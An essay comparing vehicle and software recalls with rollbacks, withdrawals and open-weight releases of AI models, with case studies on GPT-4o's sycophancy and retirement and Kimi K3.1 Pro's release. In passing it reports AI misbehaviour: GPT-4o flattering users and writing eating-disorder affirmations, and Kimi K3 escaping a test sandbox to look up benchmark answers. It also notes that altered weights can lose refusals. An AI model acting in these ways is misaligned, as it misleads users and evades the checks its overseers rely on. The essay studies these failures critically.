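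Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, since it had earlier received 12 in about seven weeks. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the first known violation, on September 22, did not lead to a citation. To judge the fix, we need to know how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus and how many times it failed to wait. Waymo should be able to estimate both from its own records.

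On November 30, 2026, Waymo announced two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second fault resembles the school bus defect because in both, the car stops as it should but sets off too soon. The two faults may have unrelated causes, but when a fix addresses one situation, it is worth testing the most similar situations too.

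### Investigations that closed

Other software fixes have held up better. In 2026, NHTSA ended an investigation into a Tesla feature that moves a parked car remotely, after Tesla sent out six updates. It also closed an investigation of about 376,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars that could lose power steering, because Tesla's 2025 recall had dealt with the fault. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the second closure in *美国结束37.6万辆特斯拉转向调查，召回后问题解决* (2026).

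A power steering fix is much easier to check than a fix for driver attention, because a driver notices immediately when the steering wheel becomes hard to turn. If complaints stop after an update, it probably worked.

Remote parking took six updates, which suggests that a maker should expect to send out several fixes and check the results of each. NHTSA would have been wrong to judge the case on the first update.

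Regulators can close an investigation without finding that a remedy worked. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard the problem had been shown to pose, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That closure shouldn't be counted as a successful software fix.

### Checking a model after a rollback or a forward fix

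The developer of a hosted model can check fairly easily whether the remedy reached everyone, at least on its own servers. Checking whether the defect is gone is harder, and a rollback needs different checks from a forward fix.

After a rollback, the developer can send the restored version a set of test questions and compare the answers with ones it saved when that version was last in use. The wording will vary, but over many questions the two sets should look alike. If they do, the developer has undone its latest change, but it still doesn't know whether the older version was any good. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 succeeded in this sense, yet the restored version also flattered people too much.

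A forward fix has no earlier version to match. The developer has to test whether the defect is gone and whether everything else still works, because new training can break something that worked before, as it did in OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI published sycophancy measurements when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It tested its models on conversations that resembled real use and scored their answers, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early samples of real ChatGPT answers, OpenAI found less sycophancy than with GPT-4o, by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users.

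This is good evidence that the forward fix did more than the rollback had, because the GPT-4o in the comparison came from after the rollback and its successor still scored almost two thirds lower on sycophancy. However, OpenAI designed both the model and the test, so its idea of flattery shaped both. The figures also don't show how much the rollback itself achieved, because OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy in April and it had no score from that launch for comparison.

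### What an outside check would need

An outsider needs access to both a defective model and its replacement to compare them. NHTSA could test Autopilot before and after the update because it had cars to test. The old version of a hosted model can disappear from public use within a day. Pinned versions help while they remain available, but someone who runs the same test twice on an unpinned name such as "chat-latest" may be testing two different models. Once a version is withdrawn, outsiders can test it only if the developer has kept the weights and agrees to give them access.

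The outsider also needs access to the rest of the product. Someone who calls a model through the API usually doesn't get the app's system prompt, its memory of earlier conversations or all of its filters. An API test will miss a defect that comes from one of these. Grok's hateful posts in July 2025 came at least partly from instructions in the version that answered people on X, so a test of the model without those instructions might have found nothing wrong.

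The test questions and the grading method have to stay the same from one version to the next. To test for flattery, a tester might show the model a weak business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see how much more favorable its feedback is when the plan is the user's. Another test is to state false claims confidently and count how often the model agrees. The tester should keep some of the questions secret, because if a developer trains its model on them, the score may improve only because the model has learned those questions.

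The number of answers a tester needs depends on the size of the change. Suppose the old version flatters the user in 15% of its answers. If a fix brings that down to 5%, about 140 answers from each version give the tester a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the fix brings it down only to 13.5%, the tester needs about 8,500 from each for the same chance. A single researcher could therefore confirm a large improvement in an afternoon, but confirming a small one, which may still matter to millions of people, takes a bigger budget.

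Even a well-designed test measures the rate of flattery only on its own questions. To estimate how much flattery people receive, the tester also needs to know how often they ask for each kind of help. A model might flatter people in half of its answers about their relationships and almost never in its answers about spreadsheets. The seriousness of that defect depends on how many people ask it about their relationships. Usage data for a model serve the same purpose as the mileage that NHTSA requested from Tesla. Only the developer and its business customers have these data, and the customers have them only for their own traffic.

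At present, only the developer can run the whole check. Business customers can rerun their own past requests on a new version and compare the answers. This is a good test for their purposes but reveals little about anyone else's. Researchers with an API account can compare any versions still available on questions they wrote themselves. They can also send the same questions to "chat-latest" every week and keep the answers. This costs little and may be the only way for an outsider to get a record of a faulty version that the developer withdraws after four days, but the researchers have to start before anyone knows about the fault.

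## What a rollback cannot reach

Even a fix that passes every test only changes what a model does from then on. People may already have acted on the faulty version's answers, and copies of that version may still be running on machines its developer doesn't manage.

### Effects that have already happened

While the flattering version of GPT-4o was running in April 2025, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have saved the affirmations and kept reading them after the rollback. OpenAI later wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

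Like a model rollback, a car recall cannot undo harm already done. If a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck in November 2023, the software update that December did nothing for the people inside. But a crash is a single event, and police and insurers usually have a record of it. Some effects of a faulty model keep causing problems after the rollback, and nobody has a list of them.

A rollback does not correct code that a model has already written. For 15 days in spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code lose track of the reasons for its earlier steps. Programmers presumably merged some of the code it wrote in that time into their companies' software. Anthropic's fix on April 10 improved only the code Claude wrote afterward, so a mistake that a programmer merged on April 2 stays in the product until somebody finds it. Anthropic published the dates of the bug, which helps because companies keep dated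 records of code changes and can recheck the ones from that period. Published text is harder to trace, since few articles identify the model version used in writing them.

AI agents also act through other software. They send emails, delete files and place orders, and restoring an older model doesn't reverse any of that. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added guidance to the Model Spec in September 2025 that agents should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. The rule is sensible because it works before anyone knows about a defect. If a faulty agent moves the wrong files to a trash folder, the user can get them back.

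Quick detection reduces these effects but doesn't undo them. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, but users had already received the flagged answers.

ChatGPT's memory feature can carry a defect into the replacement model. It saves notes about a user and gives them to the model in later conversations. The April 25 update changed when GPT-4o saved these notes, so the faulty version also determined what later versions would read. If it told a man that his theory had overturned physics, then saved a note that he was "working on a breakthrough in physics", the older model would have received that note as background about him after the rollback.

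In its account of the rollback, OpenAI doesn't mention reviewing the notes saved that week. Deleting them all would have been crude, since most were probably harmless facts, such as a user's nut allergy. OpenAI could have shown users their notes from that week and asked which ones to keep.

### Versions that are still running

A developer can retire a model from its app and its API on different schedules. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It left the API unchanged, so companies could still use GPT-4o in their own products 21 months after its launch. OpenAI reversed the order with GPT-4.5, announcing its deprecation in the API in April 2025 but keeping it in ChatGPT until June 2026.

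Pinned versions can last a year. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the name of one of its speech models to a version from December 2025. It told customers who needed the previous version, by then ten months old, to call it by its date, March 20, 2025. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it.

Advance notice of a model's retirement gives customers time to test a replacement, but it could greatly increase exposure to a defect. In the GPT-4o case, the average user was exposed for about 2.5 days. If 5% of all use had been pinned to the faulty version and had stayed there through a 60-day notice period, it would have added three days to that average, more than doubling it.

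A developer could stop serving a dangerous version within minutes, even if it had promised customers a notice period. But this would break every program that depends on that version, from hospital software to the software at a shop's returns desk. The disruption would be worth it if the model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not if it praised bad business plans.

Sometimes the developer can repair a pinned version without replacing it. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the software that prepares images for GPT-5.4, and customers didn't have to do anything. Such a repair only works if the defect is in the surrounding software or a filter can catch it.

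Rolling back a model takes another step when it is served through another company's cloud, as Anthropic found when its routing fix rolled out slowly in September 2025. OpenAI's models have been available through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026. The people affected by a faulty model may also not know which model they are using. If a bank builds a chatbot on a pinned version of a model, the model's developer can notify the bank but cannot contact the bank's customers.

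Some models run on the product itself. Tesla's driving software includes neural networks that run in the car, and phone makers install small language models that work without a connection. The maker has to send an update to replace them, so a phone that stays offline keeps the old model, just as a car that never installs an update keeps its old software.

### Whether the faulty GPT-4o reached the API

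In its public accounts, OpenAI doesn't make clear whether businesses received the April 2025 update. It consistently describes the update as a change to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT". Its April 25 release note doesn't mention the API, but in its March 27 note on the previous update, OpenAI announced that the March version was available in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and would get a dated name in the coming weeks.

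The API changelog lists no GPT-4o update in April 2025, but that is weak evidence because it doesn't list the March update either. In the OpenAI forum thread *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, a user guessed that the March version never got its dated name and was available only under a name that is reassigned to newer versions.

Customers who had pinned a dated version most likely never received the flattering update. Those who called "chatgpt-4o-latest" may have received it, and if so, they presumably got the rollback too. Pinning makes a recall harder, but in this case it would have protected customers. OpenAI advises trying the current moving name, "chat-latest", for chat but using the GPT-6 models in finished products.

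### Models trained on another model's answers

In a method called distillation, a developer sends an existing model a large number of questions and trains a new model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the existing model's abilities without requiring access to its weights, but it can also transfer faults. If the existing model flatters people in a tenth of its answers and nobody removes those answers, the new model learns from examples of flattery.

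Withdrawing a model doesn't affect another model trained on its outputs, because the second model has its own weights. In 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that test results give the accusation some support. If it is true, withdrawing Fable still would not change Kimi K3.

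A rolled-back model can also influence later models from the same company. OpenAI trains new models partly on existing models' answers and users' ratings, so the thumbs-up ratings that people gave the flattering GPT-4o could influence a later model unless someone removes them from the data. A company can remove such data from its own records, but it can't control what a competitor has collected.

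### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's system prompt, filters or monitoring. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, a file that users share directly with one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove those on people's computers. Llama was a research release, but weights stolen from a hosted service would be just as hard to recover.

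Publishing the weights creates the same situation on purpose. A Tesla contacts its maker's servers because Tesla programmed it to, but model weights contain no such program. A holder can copy them perfectly and run them offline. If the publisher built a deletion command into its own loading software, the holder could use other software.

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can also change them. Further training on a few thousand examples can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the original developer will never have tested the altered version. A corrected release from the developer does not fix these altered versions unless their owners start again from the new weights.

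In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day. The team explained on X that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required step before release. Before the model was taken down, people had downloaded the weights and uploaded their own copies, as the license allowed. Outside companies later offered the largest version as a service. Skipping the test doesn't mean the model was toxic, so there may have been little harm, but Microsoft's withdrawal didn't stop other people from distributing the model.

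A company can have some models that it can roll back and others that it can't. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o itself. In August 2025, it published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customize them on their own equipment, and it can't replace those teams' copies.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after publication

Moonshot AI began offering its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Twelve days after the launch, it published them on schedule on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

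Moonshot made its most important safety correction before either date. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

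Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removals. It tested both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defenses switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

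That is a modest reduction. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the extra training added about 57 percentage points and the removals took back 9.5, a sixth of the gain. Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that closed models more than three months old were still ahead. It also measured a higher score, 85.7%, for an open model from its competitor DeepSeek. This is a fair argument about how much one release adds to the danger, but it would let every developer publish as long as somebody else was slightly ahead.

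The table shows what Moonshot could still correct at each stage.

| Correction | October 23 to November 4 | After November 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or filters | Moonshot, for every user | Moonshot on its own service; other holders decide for themselves |
| Block someone who misuses the model | Moonshot | Moonshot on its own service, but the person can use another copy |
| Replace the weights | Moonshot, for every user | Moonshot on its own service; other holders can ignore the new version |
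| Shut the model down | Moonshot | Nobody can shut down every copy |
| Stop the publication | Moonshot | Too late; deleting the download page only slows new copying |
| Train the removed hacking skills back in | Only Moonshot | Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power |

Publication left Moonshot's control over its own service intact. It lost the ability to make a correction apply to everyone.

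Moonshot can still get corrections to people who want them. One set of loading instructions on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lets the user's computer fetch and run code that Moonshot posts there. A user who follows those instructions online without choosing a specific revision could receive corrected files the next time they load the model. Anyone who saves the files and disconnects will keep the original version.

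Filters aren't included with the weights either. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), the consultancy Anzen Research tested the older Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter, and on another company's servers, without it. The two setups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so a difference in results couldn't be attributed to the filter alone. But the second setup shows that a customer can use the official weights through a host without the filter.

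The size of K3.1 Pro gives Moonshot, or a government, slightly more leverage than the table suggests. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It takes up about 5.6 terabytes in full and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Downloading the compressed version is no obstacle, since it would take about three hours over a one-gigabit connection. Running it is harder because no single consumer graphics card can hold it.

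For now, most people who use a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro will rent it from a company with a data center, and somebody can ask that company to switch it off. Many companies may soon offer it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei already supports the model on two of its AI computing systems. Someone who has the weights could also distill them into a model small enough for a laptop.

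### Whether developers should wait before publishing

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a service, monitors its behavior, and publishes the weights only if it finds no serious problems. OpenAI used a form of staged release in 2019, when it released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over about nine months.

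The benefit depends on how long the hosted stage lasts. Suppose a model has a serious defect that users are equally likely to expose on any day, and that exposing it takes 30 days on average. The developer would have a 33% chance of finding the defect before publication if the hosted stage lasted 12 days, and a 95% chance if it lasted 90 days. The 30-day average is an assumption, but the routing error in Claude ran for a month before Anthropic corrected it, and OpenAI took longer than that to deal with GPT-4o's milder flattery.

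Kimi K3 is a more direct example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by a British and an American government testing body, records that Moonshot released the model as a service on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a sealed-off test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By about then, other companies were already running the published weights. The eleven-day wait was too short for that discovery to affect the decision to publish them.

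Waiting also reveals little about what people will do once they can remove a model's filters and retrain it, because customers of a hosted service use the developer's version with the filters on. To learn that before publishing, the developer has to treat its own weights as already leaked and attack them, or let outside testers do so. According to The Decoder, the British institute warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

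Supporters of open weights reply that publishing them allows scrutiny that no company can shut off. Outside researchers can keep an old version, run the same questions on it and its replacement, and share results that anyone can check. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot also argues that open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

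Researchers can scrutinize published weights, but the weights don't reveal the training data. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, warned that users "might not know what's in there" or whether a model sends their data back to its maker. The weights alone can't send anything, but the code that comes with them could. Researchers who find a fault in published weights can warn people but can't get every copy fixed. A developer could get much of the same scrutiny by giving researchers supervised access to the weights before publication.

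The other half of the reply is about power, and supervised access doesn't address it. A company that can correct every copy of a model can also withdraw it from people who depend on it, or change it in ways that suit only the company. Some ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A hospital that has its own copy of K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever Moonshot decides, and can pay another host if Moonshot raises its prices. Moonshot gives up less than it might seem, because it can still sell subscriptions and API access while other companies host the same model.

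No release plan provides both complete recall and complete independence, since independence means being able to refuse the developer's changes. Staged release is still worthwhile, because future holders wait only a few months for the weights and the developer can fix some defects for everybody before then. A twelve-day delay was too short for a model that solves four out of five tasks in exploiting real software. Three months would have been more reasonable, with outside testers having the weights from the start.

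## Harm done by updates and withdrawals themselves

Being able to refuse a maker's changes matters most when they make the product worse. Sometimes an update is itself defective or removes something people relied on.

### A camera repair that disabled brakes

In 2025, Volvo recalled 413,151 US cars because the rearview camera's picture might not appear when the driver reversed. The remedy was software version 3.5.14, according to a Volvo Cars notice to dealers. The company knew of no crashes or injuries from the camera fault. The new version introduced a brake fault in some plug-in hybrids and electric cars. If the driver coasted downhill for about a minute and 40 seconds without touching the pedals, in a mode that brakes the car by recharging its battery, the brake pedal could stop working altogether.

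Volvo released the faulty brake software on April 25, 2025, according to the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). Volvo received the first report of the symptom on May 13 and reproduced the fault on June 11. The next day it decided to warn owners, and on June 16 it launched a recall to fix the fault with another software update. The revised report lists 11,469 cars and three accidents, with no injuries. On July 15, about 1,000 of those cars still had the fault, and NHTSA publicly urged their owners to install the update immediately.

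For these owners, the remedy was more dangerous than the original defect. Those who had put off the camera update avoided the brake fault, which is awkward for a regulator that wants people to install updates promptly. The camera repair didn't last either, and Volvo Cars later replaced that recall with a new one covering the same 413,151 cars. It released the final software to dealers on February 16, 2026.

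In October 2025, an over-the-air update left Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids at risk of losing power without warning, because the computer that controls the hybrid system could restart while the car was moving. Jeep's maker, FCA US, used its update records to identify 24,238 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). Complaints began reaching the company on October 10, the Friday before a holiday weekend. By Tuesday, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints from owners. It telephoned FCA, whose safety staff opened an investigation the same day.

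FCA stopped the power loss with a temporary change to what it called "the backend policy", presumably settings on its own servers. On October 16 it decided to issue a recall, and it knew of no accidents or injuries. When it filed the report the next day, it was still developing a final remedy.

Drivers easily notice a sudden loss of power, so many complaints about the Jeep fault came in within four days. The Volvo fault occurred only on a long hill in a particular driving mode, and Volvo did not reproduce it until 47 days after the release.

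### When the repair can't get through

Volvo and FCA could at least repair the damage with another over-the-air update. That only works if the bad update leaves the product able to receive one.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the Windows computers it protects a new file telling its program which suspicious behavior to look for. The file had a rule that checked a 21st piece of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch partly because the test files accepted any value for the 21st piece.

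CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had affected 8.5 million devices by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not fix a computer that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's program loads early in Windows startup, so the computer could crash again before it fetched a corrected file. GeekWire reported that someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the basics, and delete the bad file. The faulty release lasted a little over an hour, but recovery took up to ten days, with about 99% of the usual number of machines online again by July 29.

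In August 2017, an update to LockState's Wi-Fi door locks left about 8% of the locks that received it unable to connect to the company's servers. The chief executive wrote to customers that this made "a remote fix impossible". Gizmodo reported that about 500 customers were affected. They could mail in the back of the lock for repair, which took five to seven days, or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement.

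On November 13, 2023, the electric truck maker Rivian sent out a software update that hung during installation and left the vehicles' screens dark. Its head of software blamed a "fat finger" for sending out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates, according to Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*. At first it wasn't clear that Rivian could fix the vehicles wirelessly. Green Car Reports noted that owners could still drive because the company keeps safety-critical systems separate from the screens.

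Rivian cancelled the update within two hours, sent a corrected version on November 15, and had repaired all 1,463 recalled vehicles by November 19, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). The fault counted as a safety defect because drivers could lose the controls for the windshield defroster. Rivian's software chief told Electrek that it affected an estimated 3% of the company's consumer vehicles. The share was low partly because owners had to start the installation themselves, and most hadn't done so within the two hours.

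Keeping a backup copy of the old software helps when the installation itself fails, as Rivian's did. It doesn't help with a fault like Volvo's, because the new brake software installed properly and nothing triggered a return to the old version. A hosted model is easier to recover than any of these products because the developer can redirect traffic away from a broken model without needing any part of that model to work, unless the fault is in the routing system.

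### Releasing to a few users first

The usual defense is to release an update in stages, as careful carmakers do, so that a bad one reaches fewer people.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages. It tried them on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't stage the files that describe threats, so a customer running an older version could still get the bad file at the same time as everyone else. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since started releasing these files in stages, with time to collect data between them, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

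Tesla limited the harm from a faulty update in October 2021 by releasing it first to a small group. Late on Saturday, October 23, it sent new software to 11,728 cars in the early-access program for Full Self-Driving. The next morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version (which owners can't do themselves), or did both. It began sending a fix on Monday morning and knew of no crashes. Some drivers were without automatic emergency braking for about a day, but only in a small part of the fleet.

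Tesla relied on owners' reports to find that fault. Automatic stopping instead uses software to monitor a measurement, such as crashes per thousand machines, and halt the release when it passes a limit engineers set beforehand. The limit has to allow for problems the update didn't cause. If one car in 2,000 shows an unrelated brake warning in a normal week, a group of 10,000 will have about five that week, so a rule that halts at the first warning would halt almost every release.

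The larger the first group, the more likely a rare fault is to hit someone in it. If a fault hits one user in 10,000, each user has a 0.9999 chance of escaping it, so the chance that it hits at least one of n users is 1 − 0.9999^n. This is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. The table gives the same calculation for faults ten times as common and one-tenth as common.

| Users in first group | Fault hits 1 in 1,000 | Fault hits 1 in 10,000 | Fault hits 1 in 100,000 |
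|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

These are the chances that the fault occurs, but the maker also has to hear about it. If only one owner in ten reports it, the group has to be ten times as large for the same chance of a report. A small first group therefore usually catches a file that crashes most computers but often misses rare faults, which then reach everyone.

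The maker also has to wait long enough between stages of a rollout. Volvo's first report of brake trouble came 18 days after the release. If Volvo had sent the software to 1% of cars, then to 10% a week later and to the rest a week after that, the last group would have received it on day 14, before the first report. With fewer cars on the new version, that report would probably have come even later. Volvo might have done better to include hybrids driven in the mountains in its first group, and to watch for cases where a driver pressed the pedal and no brake pressure followed.

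### What the waiting costs

During a staged rollout, everyone outside the first group keeps the old defect until the update reaches them. Whether the delay is justified depends on how dangerous the defect is.

In a made-up example, a fleet of 400,000 cars has a defect that causes one accident per million car-days. If a staged release held the remedy back from nearly all of them for two weeks, the defect would cause about 5.6 accidents in that time. One update in 50 is bad, and a bad one would cause 100 accidents if every car got it at once, nearly all of which staging would prevent. Staging would therefore prevent about two accidents on average, fewer than the delay would allow, so the maker should send the remedy to every car immediately. If the original defect were a tenth as dangerous, the delay would allow only about half an accident, and staging would be the better choice. Volvo's camera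 fault, with no known crashes, looks much more like this second case.

CrowdStrike had a reason to treat its threat files as urgent, because customers are exposed to a new kind of attack until the file arrives. But obvious faults show up quickly, so releasing the file to a small group an hour before everyone else would have added little risk and would probably have caught this fault.

A maker can avoid part of the trade-off by disabling the dangerous feature while testing the repair. Users lose the feature in the meantime, and sometimes permanently.

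### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Users began protesting within hours of GPT-4o's withdrawal. OpenAI changed course within a day (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*) but restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

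Bringing back GPT-4o partly undid a remedy, because GPT-5 flattered people much less and subscribers who switched back got more flattery. In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, so subscribers could keep GPT-4o for most purposes but not necessarily for the conversations that some of them valued most.

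On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said this was mainly because newer models now offered the warmth and customization that people had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It also wanted to focus on the models most people use. It didn't cite safety as a reason. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), attributes the retirement to eight lawsuits. They may well have influenced OpenAI, but its announcement doesn't mention them.

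The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o. If the total included free users, most of the people counted could not choose the model. If half of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it on a given day, 0.1% of them would still be 400,000 people.

Businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the version that ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI removed that version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", on February 17, 2026, and Wu found that the newest dated version still available was from November 2024.

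### Why users wanted it back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one of two studies of posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, covered 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

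Lai also found that people objected to the way OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to argue in terms of rights or consent (27.7%, compared with 14.9% of other posts), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This is only a correlation, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% called for continued access. Only about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

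GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into these categories. Wu has so far published checks of its sorting only for the reasons, using a sample of 200 posts, so the figures for demands are less certain. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag, so neither can show how common such attachment was among GPT-4o's users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The warning is reasonable, since a company will find it harder to withdraw a harmful model if users defend it. But grief doesn't make a complaint irrational. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning and then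 made the sensible request that OpenAI let people choose the earlier model again.

### Features that owners paid for

Carmakers remove features too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a paid option, had a setting that let the car roll through some all-way stops. It worked only below 5.6 mph and when the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled the cars and scheduled an over-the-air update for early February 2022 to remove the setting. Consumer Reports noted that Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries.

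An owner who liked the rolling-stop setting had a weak complaint, since drivers are supposed to stop at stop signs. But that owner could put off installing the update, and the risk would have fallen partly on pedestrians who had never agreed to it. A ChatGPT subscriber could not keep GPT-4o past February 13, although the person most at risk from it was usually the subscriber. The maker therefore had more power to override the user in the case where other people had less at stake. Subscribers were not the only people at stake, though, since one of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a killing.

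### When a maker should override its users

The case for overriding users is strongest when a defect is severe and other people share the danger. A month after Volvo's warning, about 1,000 cars could still lose their brakes on a long hill. Most of their owners had probably missed the message or not got round to the update, rather than weighed the risk and accepted it. If Volvo had been able to install the repair while those cars were parked, it would have protected the owners and other people on the road.

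However, the same power to force installation would have put the faulty brake software into more cars in April. When owners delay updates, good fixes spread more slowly, but faulty ones also reach fewer cars before the problem is found. That is a reason to reserve forced installation for serious defects and for remedies that have already run in other customers' cars for some time.

The other objection is that a maker that can change a product without consent can abuse that power. It can call any change a safety measure, including one that saves it money, and the user has nobody to appeal to. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 was a kind of appeal, but a poor one, because it depended on how loudly people complained and helped only those who paid.

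A better arrangement would treat safety overrides and ordinary product decisions differently. In an emergency, the maker could act first, but it should then name the danger, let someone outside the product team review the decision, and refund customers who lost a feature they had paid for. When it retires a product for commercial reasons, it has time to give more notice than the 15 days OpenAI allowed. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

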